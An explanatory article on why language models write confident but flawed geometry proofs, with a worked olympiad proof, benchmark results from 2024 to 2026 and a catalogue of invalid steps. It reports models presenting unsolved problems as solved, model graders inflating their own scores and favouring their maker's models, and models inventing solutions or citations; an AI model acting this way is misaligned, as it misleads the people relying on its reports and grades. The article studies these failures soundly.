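# Why language models write confident but flawed geometry proofs with invented lemmas, and how symbolic provers differ

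## What a geometry proof must do, and two ways a machine can write one

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. When asked for a geometry proof, it sometimes returns an argument that looks complete but is wrong, because a step does not follow from the earlier ones or because the proof relies on a lemma that is false or that no book contains. The wording is as confident as in a correct proof. Symbolic provers are an older kind of program that derives statements by fixed rules. When they fail, they typically find no proof.

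A proof is a chain of statements ending in the claim. Each statement must be a hypothesis of the problem, an already proved theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements. A lemma is an intermediate result that the writer proves or cites and then uses. A step is invalid if it does not follow, even if what it asserts is true. A gap is a step that may well be true but is given without a reason. A geometry proof also cannot rely on something just because it appears in the drawing, since the drawing shows one triangle and the theorem covers infinitely many.

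### A problem from the 2025 USA olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a two-day contest of six proof problems for high-school students. Problem 4 of the 2025 contest, which Chen's *JMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) credits to Carl Schildkraut, is short enough to prove in full but complex enough that a careless writer could make a mistake.

An altitude of a triangle is the line from one corner perpendicular to the opposite side, and the point where it meets that side is its foot. The three altitudes always pass through a common point, the orthocentre. A triangle is acute when all its angles are smaller than 90°.

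The problem starts from an acute triangle ABC with orthocentre H. The altitude from C meets AB at F, and P is the mirror image of H in line BC. The circle through A, F and P meets line BC at two points, X and Y. The task is to prove that C is the midpoint of XY.

For example, if A is (0, 2), B is (−1, 0) and C is (2, 0), then H is (0, 1), P is (0, −1) and F is (−0.4, 1.2). The circle cuts the line BC at x ≈ −0.45 and x ≈ 4.45. Those values average to 2, the x-coordinate of C. This calculation shows that C is the midpoint of the two intersections only for this particular triangle.

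### Power of a point

The proof uses one standard theorem about circles. Take a point T and draw two lines through it, the first cutting a circle at U and V, the second cutting it at W and Z. Then

TU · TV = TW · TZ.

The equation holds because triangles TUZ and TWV are similar. Their angles at T are equal, and the circle makes their angles at U and W equal, so their sides are in proportion. Rearranging the proportion gives the equation. Zhao (2011) checks the argument separately for T inside and outside the circle in the olympiad training handout *Power of a Point*, because the two pictures differ.

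We count the product TU · TV as positive when U and V lie in the same direction from T, and as negative when they lie in opposite directions. The product is then positive when T is outside the circle and negative when T is inside. On the line through the circle's centre O, the signed lengths are TO − r and TO + r, where r is the radius, so their product is TO² − r². Every other line through T that meets the circle gives the same product, so this number depends only on the point and the circle. Geometers call it the power of T.

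### The proof

Let D be the foot of the altitude from A, and let B, C, X and Y have coordinates −b, c, x and y on the line BC, with D at zero. The triangle is acute, so D lies strictly between B and C, and b and c are positive. C is the midpoint of XY exactly when x + y = 2c, so we need to prove that equation. The powers of two points with respect to the circle AFP are enough to do so.

*The power of D.* The line BC passes through D and cuts the circle at X and Y, so the power of D is xy. The line AD is perpendicular to BC and contains H, so it also contains P, the reflection of H in BC. AD therefore cuts the circle at A and P. These points are on opposite sides of D, so the power of D is also −DA · DP, which equals −DA · DH because DP = DH by reflection.

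To evaluate DA · DH, compare the triangles DBH and DAC. Both have a right angle at D. The angle at B in the first and the angle at A in the second are each 90° minus the angle C of the original triangle, since BH is perpendicular to AC and AD is perpendicular to BC. The triangles are therefore similar, so DH/DB = DC/DA, and hence DA · DH = DB · DC = bc. This gives

xy = −bc.

*The power of B.* Measured from B, the points X and Y lie at x + b and y + b, so the power of B is (x + b)(y + b). The line BA cuts the circle at F and A, so the power is also BF · BA, with a positive sign because F lies on the side AB. A second circle supplies the value of BF · BA. The angles AFC and ADC are both right angles, so F and D both lie on the circle with diameter AC, a move that Zhao makes in solving one of the handout's exercises. That circle meets the line BA at F and A, and the line BC at D and C. Applying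 the theorem to B and this second circle gives BF · BA = BD · BC = b(b + c). So

(x + b)(y + b) = b(b + c).

The left side expands to xy + b(x + y) + b². Substituting −bc for xy reduces the equation to b(x + y) = 2bc. Since b is not zero, x + y = 2c, so C is the midpoint of XY.

### Where such a proof can go wrong

The configuration of a figure is the arrangement of its parts, meaning which points lie between which others and on which side of a line or circle each point falls. The proof above used configuration several times, for instance to give DA · DP a minus sign. The proof also settles whether C lies inside or outside the circle AFP, which a hasty writer might guess. The power of C is (x − c)(y − c) = −c(b + c), which is negative, so C lies inside.

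For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had expert human graders mark eleven language models' attempts at the 2025 olympiad. One attempt at this problem by OpenAI's o3-mini relied on the unstated assumption that C lies outside the circle. The midpoint of a chord is always inside its circle, so the assumption contradicts what was to be proved. Human writers have a standard precaution against part of this trouble. Chen, for example, uses directed angles, a sign convention that lets one argument cover several arrangements.

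People make slips in these proofs as well. AoPS Wiki's *2025 USAMO Problems/Problem 4*, a page on the competition-mathematics site Art of Problem Solving, collects seven solutions. The first extends the line FC until it meets the circle again at E, to show that C is the midpoint of HE. The power of H gives AH · HP = HF · HE, but the printed solution has CH · HE on the right-hand side. It then deduces that HE = 2HF and concludes that C is the midpoint of HE, which would need HE = 2HC. In the numerical triangle above, HE is about 4.47 and 2HF about 0.89, so the deduced equation is false. The conclusion is true but does not follow from it. A reader who knows where the argument is heading corrects the letters and moves on, perhaps without noticing the error.

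Lemmas carry a different risk, because a writer can describe a false lemma as well known. Another solution on the same page relies on the fact that P lies on the circle through A, B and C, which it describes as well known. This lemma is both well known and true, since it follows from DA · DH = DB · DC by the converse of the power-of-a-point theorem. But a reader who does not recognise it still has to prove it or look it up.

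### Synthetic proofs, coordinates and added points

The proof given above is a synthetic one. Its reasons are theorems about angles, lengths and circles, and the number line along BC only keeps the signs straight. A coordinate proof turns the whole figure into equations and computes. Put A at (0, a), B at (−b, 0) and C at (c, 0). Then H is (0, bc/a) and P is (0, −bc/a), and every circle through A and P has an equation of the form

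s² + t² + us − (a − bc/a)t − bc = 0,

where (s, t) is a point of the circle and u is a number still to find. Write k for b(b + c)/(a² + b²). The foot F is then (−b(1 − k), ka), and substituting it into the equation leaves b(1 − k)(u + 2c) = 0. So u = −2c, unless k = 1. Setting t = 0 to find where the circle meets BC gives s² − 2cs − bc = 0, whose two roots add up to 2c.

The exception, k = 1, occurs exactly when the angle at A is a right angle. F then coincides with A, so the three points A, F and P no longer determine a circle. The word "acute" in the problem excludes this case. Geometers call such an exclusion a non-degeneracy condition.

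Proving a result with coordinates takes more patience than insight, and in early 2025 models solved this problem only that way. Petrov and colleagues counted 9 correct solutions in 44 attempts, all by brute-force algebra with no synthetic ideas. Most of the failed attempts tried the same kind of computation but failed to present it as a coherent series of steps.

A synthetic proof often depends on an auxiliary construction, a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention and the solver adds. The point D and the circle with diameter AC are modest examples. Chen's own solution adds more objects so that it needs less computation. Let Q be the point diametrically opposite B on the circle through A, B and C, and let M be the midpoint of QC. The lines AH and CQ are both perpendicular to BC, and the lines CF and AQ are both perpendicular to AB. These parallels imply that M is equally far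 from A, F and P, so M is the centre of the circle AFP. Because CM passes through the centre and is perpendicular to BC, it bisects the chord that the circle cuts from line BC. The proof is short once Q and M are defined, but nothing in the problem's wording suggests either point.

### How the two kinds of program work

A language model writes a proof in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for each possible next token from the problem and everything written so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. The network is first trained to predict a very large body of existing text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and training makes similar output more likely. A reasoning model has had enough of this second stage to write out long working before its answer. In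 the methods of early 2025, as Petrov and colleagues describe them, the reward depended on a clearly marked final answer, which a proof problem usually does not have. When a model writes "so BF · BA = BD · BC", it does so because that line was a likely continuation. A good model's likely continuations are mostly correct. The model may also recheck the line in its working, but that check is more predicted text, and no separate mechanism keeps a false line out of the proof.

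A symbolic prover starts from hypotheses written in a formal notation and applies a fixed list of rules. One rule might be that if the angles AFC and ADC are both right angles, then A, F, D and C lie on a circle. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prover called AlphaGeometry, whose engine applies its rules to everything it has derived so far, adds the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or nothing new follows. If it never reaches the goal, it produces no proof. The engine cannot add points to the figure, so AlphaGeometry pairs it with a small language model that proposes auxiliary constructions, while the engine does all the deducing. In a simple demonstration, the engine runs out of new deductions, the language model adds the midpoint of BC, and the proof then takes two more steps. Other symbolic provers turn the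 figure into polynomial equations and manipulate those, as the coordinate proof does. With either kind, someone must first translate the problem into the program's notation. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that experts did this by hand for its 2024 olympiad systems, whereas its 2025 language model worked from the official wording and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

The strongest language models of 2026 solve most olympiad problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the evaluation platform MathArena, reports a score of 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on that year's USAMO, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The remaining questions are what goes wrong in the proofs that still fail, and why readers have such trouble telling them from correct ones. In the experience of Petrov and colleagues, human contestants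 usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models they tested almost always presented their problems as solved; among the notable exceptions were two attempts by OpenAI's o3 at Problem 2, which acknowledged that they had no rigorous solution. Because the tone of a proof gives no warning of errors, a reader has to check every line and also look for unstated assumptions, like o3-mini's about C.

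## How often language models' geometry proofs fail, and how that has changed

Since 2024 several research groups have checked large numbers of machine-written proofs line by line. They used different problems and different standards of correctness, and most tested mathematics in general, with geometry as one part. Their results therefore don't form a single trend, but the models have clearly improved. In early 2024 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could not prove any of thirty olympiad geometry problems. In July 2026 several models earned full marks on an olympiad whose geometry problem most of the human contestants had failed to solve.

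### GPT-4 on thirty olympiad problems

The thirty problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest between national teams of high-school students. To test AlphaGeometry, Trinh and colleagues took the geometry problems set since 2000 and kept the 75% that their formal notation could express, leaving out geometric inequalities, for example. For comparison, they had GPT-4 write full proofs in ordinary language, then review and revise them over several rounds. GPT-4 solved none of the thirty, and AlphaGeometry solved 25.

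Trinh and colleagues report that GPT-4 made errors of form and meaning throughout and showed little understanding of geometry or even of the problem statements. They also note that its training data may have included published solutions to these old problems. Having seen the solutions could only have helped, so it cannot explain GPT-4's score of zero. Because the scoring was all-or-nothing, the zero does not rule out partial progress.

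In another experiment, GPT-4 only proposed auxiliary constructions (extra points and lines), and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine did all the deduction. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 15 with GPT-4's constructions, and 25 with those from AlphaGeometry's own small language model. This suggests that GPT-4 had trouble finding useful constructions as well as making valid deductions.

### The 2025 USA olympiad, model by model

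By spring 2025, reasoning models had replaced GPT-4 as the leading models, and they did somewhat better. Petrov and colleagues had eleven of them attempt each of the six USAMO problems four times. Two graders marked every solution out of 7, using a scheme the team had built from solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forums. All the graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one.

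Nine of the 44 attempts at Problem 4, the one proved above, were correct, or about a fifth. Average scores out of 7 were 5.3 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 4.4 for OpenAI's o3, 3.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.8 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 1.5 for the original DeepSeek-R1. The other six models (Grok 3, Flash-Thinking, Claude 3.7, QwQ, o1-pro and o3-mini) averaged zero. "Correct" must include solutions with a small deduction, because these averages allow at most eight perfect scores.

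The eleven models averaged 1.5 points on Problem 4, the geometry problem, which was their second-best result. They averaged 2.8 on Problem 1, a question about the digits of large numbers, and less than 0.2 on each of the other four problems. But Problems 1 and 4 were also the easiest on the exam, so the comparison mostly reflects difficulty, and a single problem is weak evidence for any claim about geometry in general.

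Two features of the study's design may have helped the strongest models. Of the four that did well overall, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the other three could have seen solutions in training. The graders also marked those four models and Grok 3 in a later round, without full anonymity.

Petrov and colleagues also tried using language models as graders, and their results give later studies reason to be cautious about doing the same. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded its own solutions an average total of 19.5 points out of 42, where the human graders had given 0.9. The marks from o4-mini were much closer to the human ones, but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, which the team estimated it gave 41.3% more points.

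### Five thousand graded proofs

Much the same team then ran a far larger study, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 expert judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Six models wrote the proofs, which covered 1,010 competition problems. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 points out of 7. For about a tenth of the proofs, two judges gave separate verdicts, and they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that a single judge errs in about 5% of cases.

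Overall, 43% of the proofs were correct. That figure partly reflects the choice of problems, since the team wanted ones that models would solve about half the time. When the models scored too high on national contests, at around 65%, the team added harder international problems. A 2025 model's failure rate therefore depended on which problems it was given. The best model's success rate was 92% on the Irish olympiad but only 18% on the IMO Shortlist, the pool of candidate problems for the IMO.

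In one part of the corpus, geometry solutions with correct final answers had faulty reasoning more often than such solutions in algebra, combinatorics or number theory. This part contains 112 problems from contests that ask only for a final answer, such as a length or an angle, and Dekoninck and colleagues checked the reasoning only when that answer was right. The result may not carry over to olympiad problems that ask for a proof, which this part of the corpus does not contain. The geometry problems may also have been harder than the others, since harder problems had more faulty proofs and the researchers compared subjects and difficulty levels separately.

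Some models reached right answers through faulty reasoning much more often than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 got similar numbers of final answers right, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### Right answers with faulty working

Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap on geometry alone in *GeoLaux*. They gathered 2,186 plane-geometry problems from China's senior high school entrance exams, of which 768 ask for a proof and the rest for a calculation. They measured the length of each reference solution in steps, counting every "because … therefore" pair as one, and gave the problems, with their figures, to 23 models that accept images. They scored each solution on whether its answer was right, and separately on whether both the answer and every step were right.

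| Model | Right answer, 1–4 steps | Faultless working, 1–4 steps | Right answer, 13–24 steps | Faultless working, 13–24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.3% | 85.9% | 71.3% | 50.0% |
| o3 (sample of 330 problems) | 94.4% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |
| o4-mini | 94.5% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5, thinking mode | 89.3% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 14.7% | 10.4% | 0.6% |

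About one in ten of Gemini's right answers had faulty working on the shortest problems, and three in ten did on the longest. For 18 of the 23 models, the rate of faultless working fell by more than half between the shortest problems and the longest. The gap between right answers and faultless working was also wider for proofs than for open-ended calculations. A proof problem states its conclusion, so a model can always end with the right one, even if its working is faulty.

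Some of the decline with length may come from the grader, which was o4-mini, given the reference solution. Fu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 solutions by hand and found that o4-mini had judged 97.2% of the individual steps correctly. A solution counts as flawless only if every step passes, so if the grader's mistakes fall at random on good and bad steps alike, it would pass a flawless four-step solution about 89% of the time and a flawless fifteen-step solution only about 65% of the time. The drop in right answers does not depend on this step-by-step marking, so the longer problems were certainly harder for the models, but it is less certain how much more often their reasoning failed.

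The model that graded the solutions was also one of the models tested, and it had the best score for faultless working on the longest problems. That score deserves some suspicion, given the bias that Petrov and colleagues found in the same model. *GeoLaux* appeared in July 2026, but most of the models in it are from 2025 or earlier, and its problems are school exercises well below olympiad level.

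### Coordinates in place of constructions

Petrov and colleagues found that the models of 2025 were generally strong at the algebra and arithmetic that a coordinate proof requires, even without outside software. The exception was the original DeepSeek-R1, which made noticeably more calculation errors. Its May 2025 version made no critical ones and had the highest score on the geometry problem. As might be expected from the models' strength in computation, all nine correct solutions to that problem were algebraic.

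According to the judges who worked with Dekoninck and colleagues, models often used coordinates or complex numbers (which represent each point by a single number), especially on easier problems where the computation stays manageable. On harder problems they tended to switch to synthetic arguments, which require keeping track of many related angles. The models often made mistakes in these, such as naming the wrong pair of equal angles in an isosceles triangle. The judges' impressions aren't backed by counts, but if they are right, the models tended to use their less reliable method on harder problems.

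*GeoLaux*, by Fu and colleagues, examines models' reluctance to add anything to the drawing by counting how often they introduced an auxiliary line, first without a hint and then with the textbook's line as an optional suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a line in 28.6% of cases without the suggestion and 83.6% with it. For o3, the rates were 10.0% and 41.4%. When Gemini did add a line, its working was faultless 72.5% of the time without the suggestion and 82.1% with it.

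Yet o3 and o4-mini scored almost as well on problems whose standard solution needs an extra line because, according to Fu and colleagues, both often used coordinates instead. Giving o3 the textbook's line even made it slightly worse overall, perhaps by disrupting its coordinate method. At school level, then, coordinates were an adequate substitute for the extra line. Petrov and colleagues doubt that this holds for harder problems, where brute-force computation rarely scales, and add that such a proof teaches the reader little about the figure.

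### The International Mathematical Olympiads of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 out of 42, according to the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Those five included the year's plane-geometry problem, Problem 2, a proof about two intersecting circles. Both models missed Problem 6, which was about covering a grid with rectangles.

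The IMO was a fairly easy test of geometry. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses difficulty ratings by Chen, whose solution to the USAMO problem appears above. By those ratings, five of the six problems were easy to medium, which had happened at only one other IMO since 2000, and the sixth was among the three hardest of the period. Epoch AI concludes that solving the five showed better reliability but no new ability. Better reliability matters for geometry proofs, though, because the best of the eleven models tested on that year's USAMO had averaged only 5.3 out of 7 on its geometry problem.

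The 2026 geometry problem, again Problem 2 in the IMO's official list, was harder. Given a triangle, the midpoints of two sides, and two interior points that satisfy a certain condition, the task is to prove a result involving the centre of a circle. The statement specifies three times that points lie strictly inside particular triangles, which fixes the configuration. Problem 4 also involves a triangle, but it is a game about cutting up a paper triangle between two players and belongs more to combinatorics.

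Human contestants struggled with Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the scores of the UK team, which tied for eighth among 117 countries. Its six members scored 7, 7, 3, 1, 1 and 0 on the problem, a total of 19 out of 42. They scored 41 out of 42 on Problem 5, which was also the middle problem of its day.

Several models got perfect scores, including full marks for the geometry proof. One was dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, as Richard Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote says that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO's organisers did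 the grading. In the same article, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reports scores of 42 out of 42 for four other models he tested himself, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Anthropic also reports a full score for Claude Opus 5.

However, a paper with a perfect score contains only one plane-geometry proof. These results are successes on the same problem, mostly by the strongest models available, and do not give a failure rate.

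The most useful record for models below the top is Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems without internet access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being shown which model had written each one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

| Model | Problem 2 (geometry) | Problem 5 (functions) | Total of 42 |
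|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 7 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 7 | 30 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 2 | 7 | 30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Median human contestant | 1 | 2 | 16 |

Only two of the eight produced a complete geometry proof. The average on Problem 2, the geometry problem, was 3.75, far below the 6.5 on Problem 5 and close to the averages on Problems 3 and 6, which are traditionally the hardest of each day. This gap may not reflect a particular weakness of models in geometry, because strong British students also earned nearly full marks on Problem 5 and less than half on Problem 2. Problem 2 may just have been much harder for anyone good enough to solve Problem 5, although the median contestant found the two about equally hard.

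Cline gave each model several attempts at each problem, more than a human contestant gets, and kept the best score. Selecting among attempts can raise scores substantially. On a set of hard problems in the Open Proof Corpus, a single proof by o4-mini was correct 26% of the time, but the success rate rose to 47% when Dekoninck and colleagues had the model write eight proofs of each problem and pick one by comparing them in pairs. Cline selected by the actual grades, which favors the models even more, so a user who asks one of them for a single proof should expect worse results than the table suggests.

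Scores also depend on how the test is run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, where its best score on the geometry problem was 4 out of 7. Cline warns that prompts, retries and the service that runs the model can change the scores. Differences in grading could also explain some of the gap.

### The 2026 USA olympiad and research problems

The USAMO allows a closer comparison over time because its format is the same each year and MathArena, whose team overlaps with that of Petrov and colleagues, has continued to test models on it. In 2025, the best of the eleven models averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. For 2026, Intelligibberish's blog post *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, which relays MathArena's leaderboard, lists 95.24% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.6% for Step-3.5-Flash, whose weights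 anyone can download. The later GPT-5.5 reached the 98% mentioned in the previous section.

These totals cover six problems on various subjects, but a total near the maximum still limits how many points a model can have lost on geometry. GPT-5.4 lost 2 of 42 points on average. Even if it had lost both on one geometry problem, it would have averaged 5 out of 7 there, and by the same reasoning GPT-5.5 would have averaged about 6. Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than 22 points, so its total is compatible with any score from zero to full marks on a geometry problem. In the spring of 2026, a few months before the perfect scores at the IMO, the scores of well-known models on the same exam still differed by a factor of two.

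Contest problems have fairly short solutions that their setters already know. The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, instead tested AI systems on ten research-level problems. It is relevant here only as a measure of how well models prove things when no contest technique fits, because it was not a geometry test. Scientific American reports that the highest score was six or seven out of ten, achieved by a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. The system was built around a ChatGPT model and could consult other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. According to the magazine, a plain language model tends either to call an unsolved problem too hard or to make up a solution or a citation. Having other models check the work and push for another attempt improved the results, but query charges came to almost $1,000 in some cases.

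## Invalid steps that a fluent argument hides

A grader may mark a proof wrong for any of several faults, some much harder to see than others. In geometry, the hardest to see concern where a point lies, because written proofs usually rely on the drawing to show this.

### Kinds of flaw and how to test for them

A single counterexample shows that a step is invalid. It is a figure in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. *When AI Teaches Geometry Wrong* (2025), a Czech university's study of 582 chatbot answers to elementary questions, lists the error of inferring that a shape with equal angles must have equal sides. A rectangle measuring 2 by 3 is a counterexample. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a step is valid.

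A gap is a step that lacks only a reason, so a reader can test for one by trying to supply the reason from what the proof has already established. For example, many proofs use the point where the bisector of angle A meets the side BC without showing that the two meet. They do meet, by a theorem that Euclid often used without justification, and a reader can add this reason without changing the rest of the proof. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges how strictly to grade such gaps. A proof lost about one point out of seven for skipping a step that follows with little work. If a proof called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, the judges were to mark the whole proof incorrect and assume that the model could not derive the step.

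A hidden assumption is a condition that a step needs but that the proof neither states nor proves. A reader can find one by listing the conditions of the theorem behind the step and looking for the line that supplies each. If a condition has no such line, the reader can try to draw a figure that satisfies the problem but breaks the condition. The step is invalid if such a figure exists; otherwise, the assumption is true and the proof only has a gap.

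A circular argument uses its own conclusion, or something equivalent, as a reason. A reader can look for circularity by asking how each cited fact would be proved and whether that proof depends on the claim. Looking for counterexamples doesn't help, because every step may be valid.

A calculation slip is a wrong result from a correct method. A reader can test whether it matters by substituting the correct value and checking whether the rest of the argument still holds. In one USAMO attempt that Petrov and colleagues print, the original DeepSeek-R1 had to determine whether a sum of eight fourth powers was divisible by 8. It calculated the sum as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, and drew the wrong conclusion. The correct sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8. This slip invalidated the argument, whereas the human solution to Problem 4 holds once its mixed-up letters are corrected.

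### A proof that every triangle is isosceles

An old puzzle gives a false proof that any triangle ABC has two equal sides. Draw the bisector of the angle at A and the perpendicular bisector of BC, and let them meet at P. (If they do not meet at a single point, the angle bisector is perpendicular to BC, so AB = AC already.) Drop perpendiculars from P to the lines AB and AC, with feet E and F.

1. Triangles APE and APF have right angles at E and F, equal angles at A and the side AP in common. They are congruent, so AE = AF and PE = PF.
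2. P lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so PB = PC.
3. The right triangles PEB and PFC have equal hypotenuses, PB and PC, and equal legs, PE and PF. They are congruent, so EB = FC.
4. Therefore AB = AE + EB = AF + FC = AC.

In the triangle with B at (0, 0), C at (6, 0) and A at (0, 8), AB is 8 and AC is 10. The two bisectors meet at P = (3, −1), just outside the triangle. The perpendiculars from P meet line AB at E = (0, −1) and line AC at F = (5.4, 0.8). Then AE and AF are both 9, PE and PF are both 3, and EB and FC are both 1, as the proof requires. The congruences all hold, but E lies beyond B, so AB = 9 − 1 = 8, while F lies between A and C, so AC = 9 + 1 = 10.

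The proof's only mistake is the false assumption that E lies between A and B. No sentence states this assumption, but the equation AB = AE + EB holds only if it is true.

Placing P outside the triangle is not enough to fix the proof. If the redrawn figure puts both feet beyond the ends of their sides, then AB = AE − EB and AC = AF − FC, and the sides again come out equal. The congruences hold in every triangle, so when the sides are unequal, exactly one foot must lie beyond the end of its side. The overshoot is half the difference between AB and AC. With sides of 9.9 and 10.1, it is only 0.1, too little to notice in a rough sketch.

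### What a figure may justify

Geometry is prone to this error because, since Euclid, written proofs have argued for equal lengths and angles in words but often left the order of points, and the side of a line on which each one falls, to the figure. In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) worked out which inferences from a figure are legitimate and gave exact rules for them.

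They start from a distinction that the philosopher Ken Manders drew. Some facts survive small distortions of a drawing, such as that a point lies between two others, that two lines cross, or that one angle contains another. Equalities do not, since even a slight distortion can make two equal segments unequal. Manders observed that Euclid reads only the robust facts from his diagrams and always justifies equalities in the text. Euclid judges by eye which of two angles is larger only when the figure shows one inside the other.

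Even when a fact shown in a diagram is robust, a reader cannot always safely infer it. Avigad and colleagues give an example in which points a and b lie on a line, and points c and d lie on opposite sides of it. The segment from c to d crosses the line at e. A typical drawing shows e between c and d, and also between a and b. The reader can conclude that e is between c and d, because they are on opposite sides of the line, but not that e is between a and b, which could be anywhere on the line. Rotating the drawing by 90° swaps the two pairs but leaves the picture looking the same. The valid inferences therefore depend on how the figure was constructed as well as on how it looks.

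The isosceles proof breaks this rule. A figure can sometimes support a claim like "E is between A and B", but constructing E as the foot of the perpendicular from P to line AB does not guarantee it.

There are two ways to avoid invalid inferences from a diagram. Nathaniel Miller's formal system requires the prover to work through every arrangement that a construction could produce, and the number of cases can grow very quickly. Avigad and colleagues instead allow only the inferences that the construction guarantees, which they consider closer to Euclid's practice. They also prove that their rules never lead to a false theorem.

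In the tests described here, models usually had to give their proofs as text. A reader who sketches a figure to follow such a proof will probably draw the arrangement the proof depends on, with E between A and B.

### Models that add where they should subtract

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled the RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems from middle school to university level, to find out how reasoning models fail. One of the easier problems has three points A, B and C on a circle with centre O, where C and O are on the same side of line AB. The task is to prove that angle ACB is half of angle AOB.

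OpenAI's o4-mini drew radii from the center O to A, B and C, giving two isosceles triangles, OAC and OBC. It labeled their angles at C as x and y, and wrote that angle ACB is x + y. That is true only when O lies inside angle ACB. If A, B and C are at 0°, 80° and 100° around the circle, the problem's condition still holds, but O is outside the angle. Here x is 40° and y is 80°, so x + y is 120°, but angle ACB is actually their difference, 40°.

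This is the isosceles mistake with angles instead of lengths. The proof then makes a similar mistake by assuming that the angles AOC, COB and BOA add up to 360°, when in this figure they add up to 200°. Together, the two false statements lead to the correct theorem, so a reader who checks only the conclusion finds nothing wrong.

A reader can tell that another of o4-mini's proofs contains an invalid step before finding it. The task was to prove that an isosceles trapezoid has equal base angles, where AB and CD are parallel and the other two sides, AD and BC, are equal but not parallel. The model dropped perpendiculars from D and C to the line AB, showed that the two resulting right triangles are congruent, and concluded that the angles at A and B are equal. It never used the condition that AD and BC are not parallel. The same argument would therefore apply to a parallelogram, whose angles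 at A and B can be 60° and 120°, so one of its steps must be invalid. The invalid step again involves the foot of a perpendicular. In the parallelogram, one foot falls outside the side AB, and the right triangle there contains the 60° angle next to the 120° angle instead of the 120° angle itself.

Guo and colleagues object instead that the right triangles in this proof collapse when the base angles are 90°. But the trapezoid would then be a rectangle, which the word "non-parallel" already excludes, so they marked the wrong line.

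O4-mini's assumption about O holds in some figures, but o3-mini's assumption in the 2025 USAMO problem, that C lies outside the circle AFP, is false in every triangle the problem allows. In the numerical triangle used earlier, the circle has radius 2.5 and C is half a unit from its centre. Petrov and colleagues report that attempts at this problem contained many errors from unproven or incorrect assumptions.

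### Errors that do not depend on position

Some invalid steps concern equalities, which a reader can at least check because they are written down. In a proof from the corpus of Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a triangle PBD with PB = PD and an angle of 2γ at B. The angle at D is also 2γ, because angles opposite equal sides are equal. Gemini correctly named BD as the base, but then claimed that the angles at P and D were equal, each 90° − γ.

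With γ = 20°, the true angles at B, D and P are 40°, 40° and 100°. Gemini's are 40°, 70° and 70°. Both sets add up to 180°, so checking the sum does not catch the mistake. The two answers agree only when γ is 30° and the triangle is equilateral. The judges also saw models confuse the orientation of angles and reverse the order of points.

Other models use examples in place of a general argument. One olympiad problem asks for a proof that, for any acute triangle, three lines obtained by reflection form a new triangle whose corners lie on the original triangle's incircle, the circle that touches all three sides. xAI's Grok 3 Mini considered the equilateral case and a specific triangle with coordinates. It attributed the discrepancies in its numbers to rounding and appealed to symmetry for all remaining triangles. The claim is true, but a few examples cannot prove it. A counterexample would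 also produce discrepancies, so the model had no grounds for dismissing them without a more exact calculation.

The clearest circular argument comes from a study in which Guo and colleagues requested a proof of the triangle inequality, AB + BC > AC in any triangle. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a proof based on the principle that a straight segment is the shortest path between two points, so the detour through B must be longer. The principle was labeled a fundamental axiom of Euclidean geometry, but in most axiom systems it is a theorem, and often a direct consequence of the triangle inequality. Adopting it as an axiom would make the proof valid but leave almost nothing to prove.

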